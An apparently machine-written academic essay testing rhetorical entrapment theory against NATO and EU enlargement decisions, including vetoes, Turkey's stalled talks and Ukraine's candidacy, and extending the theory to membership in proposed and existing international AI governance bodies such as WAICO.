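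CEPA's *NATO Has Nurtured Europe’s Better Self* makes a broader defence by comparing the region with its own past, counting nine successful coups between 1918 and 1939 in the countries that later joined. But NATO is only one of many differences between the two periods. The interwar governments also faced the Great Depression, their countries lay between two aggressive dictatorships, and the EU did not exist.

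Paul Poast and Alexandra Chinchilla tried to separate the effects of NATO and the EU statistically, using the countries that began preparing for NATO membership in 1999. Belonging to both was associated with a score about 1.7 points higher on a standard democracy scale, being only an EU applicant with a score about 0.5 points higher, and belonging to NATO alone with a score about 1 point lower. When they controlled for each country's previous score, none of these associations remained statistically significant, and the one for joint membership became negative.

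That adjustment often removes real effects, as they note, so the second set of results doesn't prove that membership achieved nothing. The negative figure for NATO alone probably reflects which countries were in that position more than the effect of NATO itself. Nearly all the 2004 entrants joined both organisations within weeks, so the countries in NATO alone were mainly Bulgaria and Romania, which didn't join the EU until 2007, and Albania, which joined NATO in 2009. These were among the weaker democracies in the group before NATO admitted them. With so few countries and such similar dates, statistics can hardly isolate NATO's contribution, and the available results favour the EU.

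### After the reward

Kelley found that none of the governments she studied had reversed a law by 2004, but she didn't take this as evidence that they believed in the laws, because the countries still wanted to enter the EU smoothly, the organisations were still monitoring them, and laws tend to stay in force. A better test would be whether governments kept the laws once the organisations had little left to offer them.

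In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament. The party passed a new constitution without the opposition's votes, rewrote the election rules, and forced many older judges into retirement. Voters returned it to power in 2014, 2018 and 2022. Freedom House had rated Hungary on a par with EU members in 1997, but downgraded it to "Partly Free" in 2019. Hot Air's *The madness of expanding NATO* (2021), an opinion piece, cites the downgrade as proof that joining NATO and the EU could not prevent a drift into authoritarianism. In Poland the Law and Justice party won the 2015 election, refused to seat lawfully elected judges on the constitutional court, and gave politicians more control over the appointment of judges. It lost its majority in 2023. The next government promised to restore the courts' independence, and in 2024 the European Commission closed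 its disciplinary procedure against Poland.

These events have reopened the debate over what NATO achieved inside its new members, as Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson observe. Rationalists can say that such events happen once countries have received their reward. After accession the EU had much less power over them. It could suspend a member's voting rights only if all the others agreed, so Hungary and Poland could protect each other. Withholding money worked better. In 2023, after the EU had frozen billions of euros, Hungary passed a law strengthening judicial independence, and the Commission then released about €10 billion. This looks very similar to one of Kelley's cases.

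But Hungary is also a problem for Schimmelfennig. He and his co-authors had argued that membership could lock in reforms where the main parties were liberal or where liberal parties competed with others. In the 1990s Hungary was as good an example as any of a country whose main parties were liberal, and Fidesz itself had begun as a liberal party. Perhaps the party changed, and the costs of compliance changed with it. If so, the theory explains why a government complies at a given time but is little help in predicting whether the next one will.

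Socialization theorists can reply that NATO taught officers and officials, while the people who rewrote Hungary's constitution were party politicians who answered to voters. Most of the countries that joined the EU in 2004 have not gone as far as Hungary, and Orbán won six years after accession, a slow reaction if the reward of membership had been the only restraint. The Polish election of 2023 suggests that many citizens valued what the government was dismantling, although they may have learned this more from their own history than from Brussels. Owens's *EU and NATO Enlargement and the Populist Backlash Thesis* reports research by the political scientist Hilary Appel, who disputes the common assumption that illiberal politics in the region grew in response to enlargement. If she is right, the backsliding isn't evidence that the teaching by the EU and NATO provoked resentment, but it gives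 no sign that the teaching protected anyone either.

Romania, which Gheciu, Kelley and the nine-country study all examined, came close to a similar turn. In late 2024 its constitutional court annulled a presidential election after a far-right candidate won the first round, and the pro-European Nicușor Dan won the repeat election in May 2025. In Shutiak and Zamfir (2025), *Lessons from the Romanian experience in NATO and the EU*, the interviewer remarks that the country seemed to have "miraculously avoided" an anti-western path. The remark suggests that pro-western belief in Romania was not secure, but the danger came from voters, and Gheciu's claim was about officials.

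Hungary and Poland fit thick socialization badly. Researchers studied them less closely because they were among the first countries to meet NATO and EU standards. Kelley's research and the nine-country book examined countries that were breaking the norms. In the 1990s, nobody seems to have had a way to tell whether a government believed in judicial independence or had not yet had a reason to oppose it.

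### What a candidate had to show

Existing members judged candidates by their laws and elections because they could not observe belief, and they sometimes settled for less than they had asked. In June 1994, Latvia's parliament passed a citizenship law with quotas that would have let only about 2,000 people a year become citizens. Council of Europe officials had warned that this would rule out membership. Prime Minister Valdis Birkavs had the law sent back to parliament, which replaced the quotas by late July. The new version still gave no automatic citizenship to stateless children and made almost all elderly applicants take a language test, but the Council of Europe recommended Latvia for membership anyway. Kelley describes these weeks as a negotiation over what would be enough for membership.

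This weakens the view that NATO and the EU admitted candidates because they had absorbed the organisations' values, but it leaves entrapment theory largely intact. Advocates of enlargement needed a candidate that met the published standard, even if its compliance was thin, and a reluctant government could not easily argue that the Slovaks or Latvians were insincere. Toomas Ilves, Estonia's foreign minister, said that a country wanting to join had to accept the organisation's norms or stay out. Members are bound too, since a government that sets conditions and then refuses a candidate that has met them breaks its own terms.

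A reluctant member that supports conditions to gain time can therefore be committed by them once candidates meet them. This is an inference from evidence about the candidates, because none of these studies followed what French or Spanish officials said when Slovakia passed the laws they had asked for. Reluctant members can now also cite Hungary to argue, as they could not in 1997, that a candidate's laws on the day it joins are a poor guide to what its governments will do ten years later.

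## Later admissions and vetoes as tests, 2004–2026

Schimmelfennig developed the theory of rhetorical entrapment from the decisions of the 1990s, so those decisions are a weak test of it. Later cases are a fairer test because they did not shape the original theory. Since then, governments have opened accession talks with Turkey and let them lapse, blocked North Macedonia for more than a decade, and granted candidate status to Ukraine while it was at war.

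### Turkey's accession talks

Supporters of the theory count the opening of accession talks with Turkey in October 2005 as a success for it. Turkey was a difficult candidate because it was poorer and more agricultural than any member and, with more than 70 million people, was on course to become the largest. In March 1997 the conservative and Christian Democratic group in the European Parliament described the EU as a Christian community and ruled out admitting a Muslim country, with the support of the German, Spanish, Belgian and Irish heads of government. That December the EU left Turkey off its list of candidates because it judged, fairly, that Turkey did not meet the Copenhagen criteria.

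Two years later the EU recognised Turkey as a candidate, although its human rights record had hardly improved. Shame doesn't explain this, and the theory's supporters don't claim it does. Turkey had reacted to its exclusion by suspending talks about Cyprus and threatening to block the EU's use of NATO facilities. New ministers in Germany and Greece were also friendlier to Turkey than their predecessors.

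Once the EU had made this commitment, it had to judge Turkey by the same criteria as other candidates, which ruled out objections to its religion. In December 2002 EU leaders promised to open talks "without delay" if they found two years later, on the Commission's advice, that Turkey met the political criteria. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government then reformed the courts, extended civilian control of the army and gave the Kurdish minority more rights. The reforms also weakened the secular officials and officers who opposed his party. In 2004 the Commission recommended opening talks.

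By the following autumn the opposition had grown. French and Dutch voters had rejected the EU's constitutional treaty, and many politicians partly blamed dislike of enlargement. Cyprus, whose north Turkish troops occupied, had joined the EU and could veto the talks. Opponents tried to make a "privileged partnership" an alternative goal of the negotiations and to make Turkey recognise Cyprus first, but they got neither. As entrapment theory predicts, governments that wanted to refuse gave way once the candidate had met the published conditions. However, opening the talks did not commit them to finishing the negotiations. The German government that agreed to the talks also still favoured Turkish membership, because Angela Merkel, who had campaigned for the privileged partnership, became chancellor only in November.

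The EU's criteria soon constrained Turkey's supporters instead. Turkey had promised to extend its customs union with the EU to Cyprus, but it would not admit Cypriot ships and aircraft. In December 2006 the members agreed not to open eight negotiating chapters, and not to close any, until it did. Governments that favoured Turkish membership could hardly object, since Turkey had broken its promise. As Erdoğan's rule became more authoritarian, the criteria that had once helped Turkey became a reason to stop negotiating. The talks have been at a standstill since 2018, and in November 2026 the Commission concluded that the causes remained, according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress*.

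Turkey's case therefore never provided the theory's hardest test, which would have been a democratic Turkey that had finished its accession negotiations and was still as expensive to admit as in 1997.

### Eleven vetoes

In the debate that Leuffen and colleagues published in 2024, Sedelmeier looked for evidence against the theory. He collected formal vetoes, including temporary ones, at any stage from the recognition of a candidate to the ratification of its treaty. Ideally, he would have counted every case in which a member expected to lose from a candidate's accession and checked how often it used its veto, but expected losses are hard to measure.

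He derived two hypotheses from Schimmelfennig's 2003 book. The first is that members veto enlargement only for reasons that fit the community's norms. The second is that members use a veto they can't justify by those norms only if they have themselves moved away from the community's liberal democratic identity. The table gives his judgements in words instead of his plus and minus signs.

| Candidate and club | Blocked by | Years | Legitimate objection? | Blocking member diverges? | Fits the theory? |
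|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, EC | France | 1963 | partly | no | partly |
| Britain, EC | France | 1967 | partly | no | partly |
| North Macedonia, NATO | Greece | 2008–2018 | no | no | no |
| North Macedonia, EU | Greece | 2009–2018 | no | no | no |
| Croatia, EU | Slovenia | 2008–2009 | no | no | no |
| Turkey, EU | Cyprus | since 2009 | yes | no | yes |
| North Macedonia, EU | France | 2019–2020 | no | no | no |
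| Albania, EU | France, Denmark, Netherlands | 2019–2020 | partly | no | partly |
| North Macedonia, EU | Bulgaria | 2020–2022 | no | partly | partly |
| Sweden, NATO | Turkey | 2022–2023 | no | yes | yes |
| Sweden, NATO | Hungary | 2022–2024 | no | yes | yes |

President de Gaulle's vetoes against Britain were partly justified because Britain wanted to renegotiate the founding treaty and seemed hostile to closer union. Cyprus could justify its veto against Turkey because Turkey did not recognise it as a state. Greece and Slovenia had no comparable justification. Greece wanted its neighbour to stop calling itself Macedonia, and Slovenia wanted a better deal over a sea border with Croatia. France said the EU should reform its admission procedure before starting talks with North Macedonia, although years of talks would have left plenty of time for reform. In Albania's case, President Macron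 could also cite weak action against corruption and organised crime.

In the table, three vetoes fit the theory, four contradict it and four are unclear. Sedelmeier's conclusion also lists four contradicting cases: Greece, France and Bulgaria against North Macedonia, and Slovenia against Croatia. However, it counts Greece's two vetoes as one and adds Bulgaria's, which the table marks as unclear. Bulgaria's case is unclear because its democracy was among the most troubled in the EU at the time but less defective than Hungary's or Poland's.

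The second hypothesis does worse than these totals suggest. Seven of the eleven vetoes had no legitimate justification, and the hypothesis predicts that all seven would come from members that had drifted away from liberal democracy. Turkey and Hungary clearly had, and Bulgaria had to some extent, but the other four vetoes came from Greece, Slovenia and France. Sedelmeier still thinks the theory has significant explanatory power, but that the community restrains its members less than expected.

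North Macedonia changed its name to satisfy Greece, then had to wait for France, and then faced Bulgaria's demands about its language, its identity and the rights of its Bulgarian minority. In November 2026 it had still not amended its constitution to name Bulgarians among its peoples, according to Babel's *The European Commission published a report on EU enlargement* (2026). Advocates had a good case for shaming all three members, but the longest veto, Greece's, ended only when the two countries reached an agreement.

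The coding depends on what counts as a community norm, which can change. At a summit with Western Balkan leaders in November 2026, the European Council's president, António Costa, called good neighbourly relations one of the "key preconditions" for joining, according to The Brussels Times' *Western Balkans edge closer to EU as Brussels demands more reforms*. If this is part of the standard, a government with a grievance against a neighbour can present its veto as a defence of the rules. Several of the cases that Sedelmeier codes as contradicting the theory would then fit it better, even though the governments' behaviour had not changed.

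Schimmelfennig answered that formal vetoes are rare and therefore an unrepresentative sample. Members usually object informally, and the EU's institutions then avoid calling for a decision. At least once a year, the members have also jointly decided not to let some candidate advance. He conceded that some of these decisions would count against his explanation, including the long refusal to offer Ukraine any prospect of membership, but argued that many others were justified because the candidates fell short of liberal democratic standards. A complete test would also include the decisions in favour of candidates.

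He also argued that most of the deviant cases fall outside the period in which members shared a liberal democratic norm, which Thomas dates from 1969 to 2005. Later applicants were less democratic than the Central Europeans had been when they joined, which made opponents harder to shame. The French referendum of 2005 had also made enlargement an issue that could lose governments votes.

The dates support Thomas, since none of the eleven vetoes falls between 1967 and 2008. But this defence confines the theory to a few decades, including the years it was devised to explain. The defence would be circular if the selfish vetoes were the only evidence that the consensus had collapsed, but Thomas also cites arguments among the members about religion and the EU's capacity to absorb newcomers. However, his dating applies to the EU, and Greece's first veto was in NATO.

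### Sweden's wait

Sweden and Finland applied to join NATO at the same time, but Finland joined in April 2023 and Sweden had to wait until March 2024 because Turkey and Hungary delayed ratifying its accession. Sweden should have been an easy candidate for NATO's advocates of enlargement, since its democracy was older and more secure than that of any country NATO admitted in the 1990s and almost every ally wanted it in.

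Before ratifying Sweden's NATO accession, Turkey wanted Sweden to act against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a militant group, the United States to approve the sale of F-16 fighter jets, and the EU to reopen Turkey's path to membership. Hungary gave no substantive reason abroad for its delay, but at home its government said it was responding to Swedish criticism of Hungarian democracy. If this was the real reason, shaming backfired, because Sweden had criticised Hungary in the name of shared values and Hungary responded by delaying Sweden's accession.

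Sedelmeier counts Turkey's and Hungary's vetoes of Sweden in the theory's favour because neither government was still committed to liberal democracy. This approach is better than treating every failed appeal as an exception, since democracy ratings are available before a government casts its veto. But both governments had already accepted Finland, which is just as democratic as Sweden. Their indifference to the community's norms may explain why they felt free to block a candidate, but only their grievances explain why they chose Sweden. Bargaining easily explains Turkey's veto.

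Thomas Risse, who as Risse-Kappen had studied how allied norms influenced American policy in the Cold War, argues more broadly in the same debate that a community's members cannot shame governments that reject its order or don't care about their reputation in it. Finland's and Sweden's appeals did not persuade Turkey and Hungary, and he calls the eventual deals "purely transactional". Governments can also use liberal language to attack the liberal order, as Vladimir Putin did when he presented his invasion of Ukraine as a defence of the human rights of Russians living there.

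Schimmelfennig mostly agrees. He thinks shaming can still work on insincere leaders if they want the community's approval, but Orbán and Erdoğan no longer seem to want it very much. Their critics then have to address voters at home, which Risse also recommends. Antoaneta Dimitrova, another contributor, argues that a government is likely to give way only if upholding the community's values also earns it support at home. This condition is more useful than asking whether leaders care about their reputation, because researchers can use elections and polls to check whether defying Brussels is popular.

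### Refugees and hypocrisy

Sandra Lavenex raises a different problem, asylum policy, in the debate that Leuffen and colleagues collected. The EU professes human rights as a central value, and its members have committed to protect refugees under the 1951 Geneva Convention and the EU's own asylum laws. If exposing inconsistency forces governments to act, refugees and their advocates should have strong leverage. Instead, the EU has built an ambitious asylum system and invested heavily in keeping people from reaching it. Lavenex calls this organised hypocrisy, in which an organisation keeps professing a norm while acting against it.

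Schimmelfennig replies that his theory concerns a community of European states. The EU owes refugees protection under international law, but it does not have to treat them as members. He thinks this partly explains why the EU received Ukrainian refugees more generously than others, since they came from a potential member state.

This explains why refugees can't claim membership, but Lavenex's objection is about broken promises, and the EU has promised to protect refugees. Enlargement may be different for practical reasons. A candidate government attends meetings, has allies among the members and asks for a decision that somebody must visibly refuse. People kept out by a border fence have none of these advantages. Most voters also ignored eastern enlargement in the 1990s, whereas many care about immigration, so a minister who gives way to criticism in Brussels on immigration may lose his job.

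### NATO's promise to Ukraine and Georgia

At Bucharest in April 2008 NATO's leaders declared that Ukraine and Georgia "will become members of NATO". The United States had wanted to give both countries a Membership Action Plan, the programme that prepares candidates for entry. Germany and France opposed this, and the leaders compromised by promising membership without the plan. The promise was about as firm as the one the EU made at Copenhagen in 1993. The first countries covered by the Copenhagen promise joined the EU eleven years later, but after eighteen years neither Ukraine nor Georgia has joined NATO.

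Entrapment easily explains the Bucharest promise itself. The reluctant members refused the practical step and accepted a sentence that required nothing of them at the time. But further steps did not follow, although Ukrainian leaders have quoted the sentence ever since. In 2023 the allies wrote that they would invite Ukraine when they agreed and conditions were met, which the treaty already allowed them to do. Opponents of admission had evidently not been silenced, since in February 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said openly that Ukrainian membership was not a realistic outcome of a peace settlement.

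Georgia and Ukraine both had weak institutions in 2008, so the reluctant NATO members had a defensible reason to wait. Russia's conduct was probably more important. It invaded Georgia four months after the Bucharest summit and Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022, so admitting either country would have meant promising to defend a state with Russian troops on its territory. Small steps entrap a government only if the drawbacks of refusing grow faster than those of accepting, and in NATO's dealings with Ukraine the drawbacks of accepting grew faster.

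NATO invited the Baltic states to join in 2002, while Russia was cooperating with the West. Ukraine's experience suggests that the allies would have found reasons to delay the invitation if Russia had been more threatening.

### Ukraine applies to the EU

The EU responded differently. Ukraine applied for membership five days after Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, and its application looked hopeless. The EU had designed its policy for eastern neighbours as an alternative to membership. Ukraine had signed an association agreement in 2014, but Dutch voters rejected it in a consultative referendum. The Dutch government ratified it only after all EU members had stated in writing that it gave Ukraine no prospect of joining.

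President Volodymyr Zelenskyy argued that Ukraine was fighting for the EU's own values, telling the European Parliament in 2023 that his country was defending the European way of life. A day earlier, he had talked to the British parliament about British character and the Second World War. Dimitrova regards this tailoring as typical of rhetorical action, which appeals to the commitments of a particular audience. Zelenskyy also shamed individuals, as when he challenged Orbán in 2022 to visit the memorial on the Danube in Budapest to Jews murdered there during the Holocaust.

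In March 2022 the EU's leaders declared that Ukraine "belongs to our European family". The Commission gave its opinion barely two months after receiving Ukraine's answers to its questionnaire, and in June the leaders made Ukraine and Moldova candidates. Charles Michel, who chaired their summits, linked the decision to the defence of freedom and democracy in almost the same terms as Zelenskyy. In 2023 Michel urged the EU to be ready for new members by 2030.

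Dimitrova takes this echo as a sign of entrapment. The echo shows that Zelenskyy's arguments reached EU leaders, but Michel was not a reluctant member and had no veto. The Dutch government would be a better example, because it insisted on denying Ukraine a prospect of membership and then consented to one about six years later. Only its own records could show whether it felt shame, feared Russia or had changed its mind, and these are not yet available.

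Orbán was the clearest case of a reluctant leader. For weeks before the December 2023 summit on whether to open accession talks, he threatened to use his veto. He then left the room, and the other 26 leaders took the decision without him. According to Dimitrova, this was part of a deal in which the Commission released €10.2 billion of Hungary's frozen funds. Officially, the Commission released the money because of Hungary's new law on judicial independence. But Orbán stopped objecting only when the money arrived, so it looks like a side payment. Leaving the room let him tell Hungarian voters that he had not agreed.

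### Entrapment or geopolitics

The main alternative explanation is geopolitical enlargement, in which members admit a country mainly to keep it out of a rival's control and pay less attention to its reforms. Dimitrova accepts that the war in Ukraine was necessary for the EU's change of policy but doubts that it was sufficient. Russia had already seized Crimea, and Russian and Chinese influence in the Western Balkans was obvious. The EU revised its enlargement policy in 2018 and 2020 in response, but the Western Balkan candidates moved no faster. Russia's 2008 war against Georgia did not bring an offer of membership either. The United States, Britain and Canada supported Ukraine without admitting it to any organization.

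The earlier threats, though, were much smaller than an invasion that sent millions of refugees into the EU, and the invasion could have changed governments' calculations without rhetorical pressure. An explanation that relies on Ukraine's heroism also fits Moldova poorly, since Moldova became a candidate on the same day without fighting a war. The EU may have felt bound to treat threatened neighbours consistently, or it may have wanted to secure the whole border. Bosnia and Herzegovina also became a candidate in December 2022 despite serious shortcomings, which makes geopolitics look more important.

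Schimmelfennig combines the two explanations. He thinks the membership norm itself has changed, so that a country can now earn a claim to join by defending the European order and resisting Russia. This resembles the anti-communist norm of the 1950s. The EU did not justify its 2022 decisions by Ukraine's progress on reform, and he writes that it would have seemed "pedantic" to keep bringing up Ukraine's failings while the country was fighting for survival. If so, shame still played a role, but the standard that made refusal shameful was no longer mainly about courts and elections.

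Debates in the European Parliament give some evidence of who felt bound by this language. In *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse*, Hunter, Wunsch and Bélanger hand-coded more than 1,700 statements about enlargement from 2019 to 2024. After Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, members who already favoured enlargement became more committed to it, but sceptics did not change their minds. Supporters extended their arguments from Ukraine most strongly to Moldova and Georgia, less strongly to the Western Balkans and hardly at all to Turkey.

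Hunter and colleagues call this rhetorical entrapment, but it doesn't meet Schimmelfennig's definition, which requires that the trapped politician wanted to refuse. Their results for the radical right come closer to what he describes. Its members urged caution about Ukraine's candidacy in the first months and then mostly stopped talking about it. After June 2022 the Identity and Democracy group mentioned Ukraine only eight times, fewer than any other party family, although it had organised several debates on the country. They were silent without being persuaded, as his theory expects of trapped opponents. But they seem to have kept quiet more to avoid a quarrel with voters who sympathised with Ukraine than to protect their standing among colleagues. They also gave up little by staying silent, since members of the European Parliament don't decide whether to open accession talks.

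### The position in late 2026

Talks with Ukraine formally began in June 2024, but Hungary's opposition kept them from advancing for two years. After Péter Magyar replaced Orbán in 2026, the members agreed in June to go ahead with Ukraine and Moldova, as RFE/RL reported in *EU Members Agree To Advance Accession Talks For Ukraine And Moldova*. By mid-October the EU had opened four of the six clusters of negotiating chapters with each country.

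Hungary continued to obstruct the talks under Magyar. It first held back two clusters until Ukraine's parliament allowed more teaching in minority languages, including Hungarian, and then delayed the last two. Ukraine's ambassador to the EU said Budapest only wanted time to read several hundred pages of documents (Hyra, *Ukraine wants to stay connected to Moldova on its path*). EU diplomats, however, thought the new government did not want to look soft on Kyiv after years of anti-Ukrainian rhetoric under Orbán (NV, *Венгрия согласилась на открытие последних двух кластеров переговоров*, 2026). On 20 November the member states' ambassadors approved the next step for both clusters without discussion (UA.News, *Hungary has lifted its veto on moving forward with negotiations*, 2026).

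Sedelmeier's second hypothesis implies that illegitimate vetoes should become less likely as a government returns to the community's values. The change of government shortened the delays but didn't end them at once. The first demand had some legitimacy, because protecting minorities is one of the Copenhagen criteria. The second delay had no public justification. If the diplomats are right, Magyar was constrained by what Hungarian voters had been hearing for years, which means that rhetoric hindered enlargement.

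The Commission's reports of 4 November 2026 describe large differences among the countries that want to join the EU. The table draws on The Brussels Times and Babel.

| Country | Progress | Next target or main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | all 33 chapters open, 21 provisionally closed | finish talks in December 2026 |
| Albania | all clusters open, 4 chapters provisionally closed | finish by the end of 2027; rule of law, large protests |
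| Moldova | 4 of 6 clusters open | finish by early 2028 |
| Ukraine | 4 of 6 clusters open | finish by the end of 2028; courts, corruption |
| North Macedonia | preparing to open its first cluster | constitutional amendments on Bulgarians |
| Serbia | no substantive progress | low alignment with EU foreign policy |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | "increasingly disengaging" | laws on the judiciary |
| Kosovo | reforms stalled in a political crisis | functioning of the judiciary |
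| Turkey | talks at a standstill since 2018 | repression of the opposition |
| Georgia | process "de facto halted" | a "candidate country in name only" |

A purely geopolitical policy would probably put Ukraine first. For the first time, the Commission separately assessed each candidate's contribution to the EU's security, and it gave Ukraine the highest rating. Yet Moldova is ahead of Ukraine because it has done more to reform its courts and fight corruption. On 19 November the Commission sent the member states a positive assessment of Moldova's interim benchmarks on the rule of law, according to Європейська правда's *Президент Румунії закликав відкрити останні кластери щодо вступу в ЄС* (2026). Ukraine cannot provisionally close any chapter until it meets its own benchmarks, which the Commission expects it could do by the end of June 2027.

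Marta Kos, the commissioner for enlargement, said in December that the hardest part of her job was "to demand the same of Ukraine as other candidate countries", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Demanding reforms from war-time Ukraine ‘most-difficult’ but necessary part of job* (2026). Ivanna Klympush-Tsintsadze, who chairs the Ukrainian parliament's committee on EU integration, told Hyra that Ukraine's sacrifices for Europe's security are not enough to earn accession. Schimmelfennig had predicted in 2024 that attention would return to reform if the military threat subsided and candidates came closer to joining, but it returned while the war was still going on. Geopolitics may therefore explain which countries became candidates better than it explains which will be admitted.

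The order also fits a bargaining explanation. Montenegro has only about 620,000 people, so members can admit it with almost no effect on their budgets or voting power. Ukraine's enormous farm sector has already caused disputes. Poland, Hungary and Slovakia banned imports of Ukrainian grain in September 2023, although Poland had been one of Ukraine's strongest supporters. The Commission has since proposed limits on Ukrainian farmers' access to the EU's market and funds, under pressure from Poland and France among others, according to N1's *Zaokret u Budimpešti*. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, replied that such limits must be temporary and proportionate. But hard terms fit entrapment as well as bargaining, and Spain and the countries that joined in 2004 faced similar restrictions.

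Member states will also have to ratify any accession treaty. In a poll cited by UA.News' *Prezydent Rumunii ma nadzieję, że w grudniu zostaną otwarte ostatnie obszary negocjacyjne* (2026), 53 percent of EU residents said that Ukraine should not join in the next few years. The French constitution requires a referendum on a new member's accession treaty unless three fifths of parliament vote to do without one. Candidates can remind a French president of promises he and his predecessors made, but they can't do this with most referendum voters, who have promised Ukraine nothing.

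## Could an international AI agency be trapped by its own talk of safety and openness?

Zelenskyy could quote decades of speeches about a free and united Europe, whereas a country seeking to join an international AI agency would have much less to quote because no such agency exists. Governments have signed declarations on artificial intelligence, linked their testing institutes and, in July 2026, founded a cooperation organisation in Shanghai, but no international body appears to license, inspect or share the most advanced AI systems. Nobody seems to have applied rhetorical entrapment to such a body, so the argument here extends the theory beyond the cases its defenders have studied.

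People who propose an international AI agency tend to promise everyone protection from dangerous AI and a share of the benefits. Western leaders made their promises to Eastern Europe when it seemed unlikely that they would have to keep them. Governments could make promises about AI just as lightly, and applicants could later hold them to those promises.

### What the proposals offer to outsiders

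*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes several possible bodies, including one that would set standards and govern AI internationally. Ho and colleagues think it may need to cover all countries, particularly "those whose firms are on the frontier of AI development". They expect friendly countries to form smaller clubs, which can decide more easily but may find it harder to recruit other countries later. Another body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would develop advanced systems or contract for access to them, so that a broad group of countries could use them.

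An agency that makes safety rules would usually want more members, because the rules protect members better when more countries follow them. An agency that shares AI models would have reason to stay small. An extra user barely reduces what the others get from a shared model, but each government that holds a copy is another place it could be stolen from. An agency that did both could let a country take part in its rules but deny it access to its models, much as the EC offered association in place of membership.

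*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, suggested that an international organisation should certify countries whose regulation meets its standards, and that certified countries should refuse imports containing AI from uncertified ones. In the same year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Its members would allow no other institution to develop the most advanced AI, and they would share the benefits. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own developers, share the benefits with other countries, and stop non-members from undercutting these efforts.

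In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the race towards superintelligence, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition of states and are the first members of the Executive Council that governs it. MIRI expects that "other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development may be included", but argues that limiting the number of members keeps the agreement responsive.

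Under the certification proposal, an applicant could argue its case by asking the inspectors to apply their published standard. It would have almost no such argument under MIRI's draft, which bases council seats on power, so a small country with excellent safety laws could not accuse the council of hypocrisy for leaving it out.

### Existing AI bodies and their members

Several AI bodies already have members and professed principles. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded fifteen AI governance instruments by how they admit members and what they emphasise. The breadth score in the table runs from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a universal body. The orientation score is negative where rights and safety dominate and positive where sovereignty, development and openness do.

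| Body | Entry | Breadth | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | shared values | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| Global Partnership on AI | shared values | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | club | 0.55 | −0.5 |
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | club | 0.60 | −1.0 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | open to all | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| WAICO, as China proposed it | open to all | 1.00 | +2.0 |

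Across the fifteen cases, the bodies that screen members by shared values also emphasise rights and safety, while those open to all are readier to put sovereignty and development first. The scores are the judgements of the research team, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and nobody else has checked them yet. If the pattern is right, it hurts applicants, because the governments that talk most about safety and those that talk most about openness have largely put their principles into different organisations, so an outsider can seldom appeal to both principles in the same one.

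The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 as a group of mostly advanced economies, not including China, that committed themselves to human rights and shared democratic values. In 2024 it merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, and its members now share the OECD's AI principles. At the 2019 G20 summit, China had endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. China does not appear to have tried to use this endorsement to join the partnership, but it could cite it in an application, along with the partnership's own standard. Critics would reply that endorsing a principle is different from following it.

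The network of AI safety institutes started in 2024 with the EU and nine countries, including Kenya, and again without China. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Because the new name describes a technical job, outsiders would find it harder to shame the members with it than with a promise to keep the world safe.

The summits admitted countries on a different basis. Britain invited China to Bletchley in 2023, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak defended this by saying that a serious strategy had to try to engage all the leading AI powers. This argument relied on China's capability, so he didn't need to say that China shared British values. China signed the declaration there but was not among the ten countries whose leaders signed with the EU in Seoul the following year. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a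 declaration on inclusive AI that China did sign. Governments could sign some texts and not others, so nobody had to be refused membership.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the nearest thing to a universal AI club. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a post-Soviet communications body, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. None of these involves inspecting a laboratory or holding a dangerous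 model, so new members pose little risk to existing ones.

When China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said any willing government could join (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*). The foreign minister, Wang Yi, again welcomed all parties in June 2026 (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). Two weeks after the founding ceremony, eight more countries signed: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, 2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*).

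Waico is not known to have refused any applicant, so the entrapment argument has not been tested there. Entrapment needs a member that wants to say no, and China gains influence from every country that joins. In November 2026 the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. Like Western talk about Poland during the Cold War, the invitation carries little risk of being accepted. But if a later American government applied in order to argue about the standards from inside, China would find it very awkward to refuse.

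The first admissions also limit the reasons members can later give for rejecting applicants. Russia is a founding member although it is fighting a war of conquest in Ukraine, so WAICO could hardly reject another country for violating the UN Charter. Beijing could still exclude Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, without contradicting anything it has said about welcoming governments, because it does not regard Taiwan as a state.

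At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. Excluded countries could quote this against almost any club of AI powers, but shaming works by holding an actor to its own stated principles, and most governments can ignore someone else's. Guterres spoke for the UN, and the United States has not promised every nation a seat.

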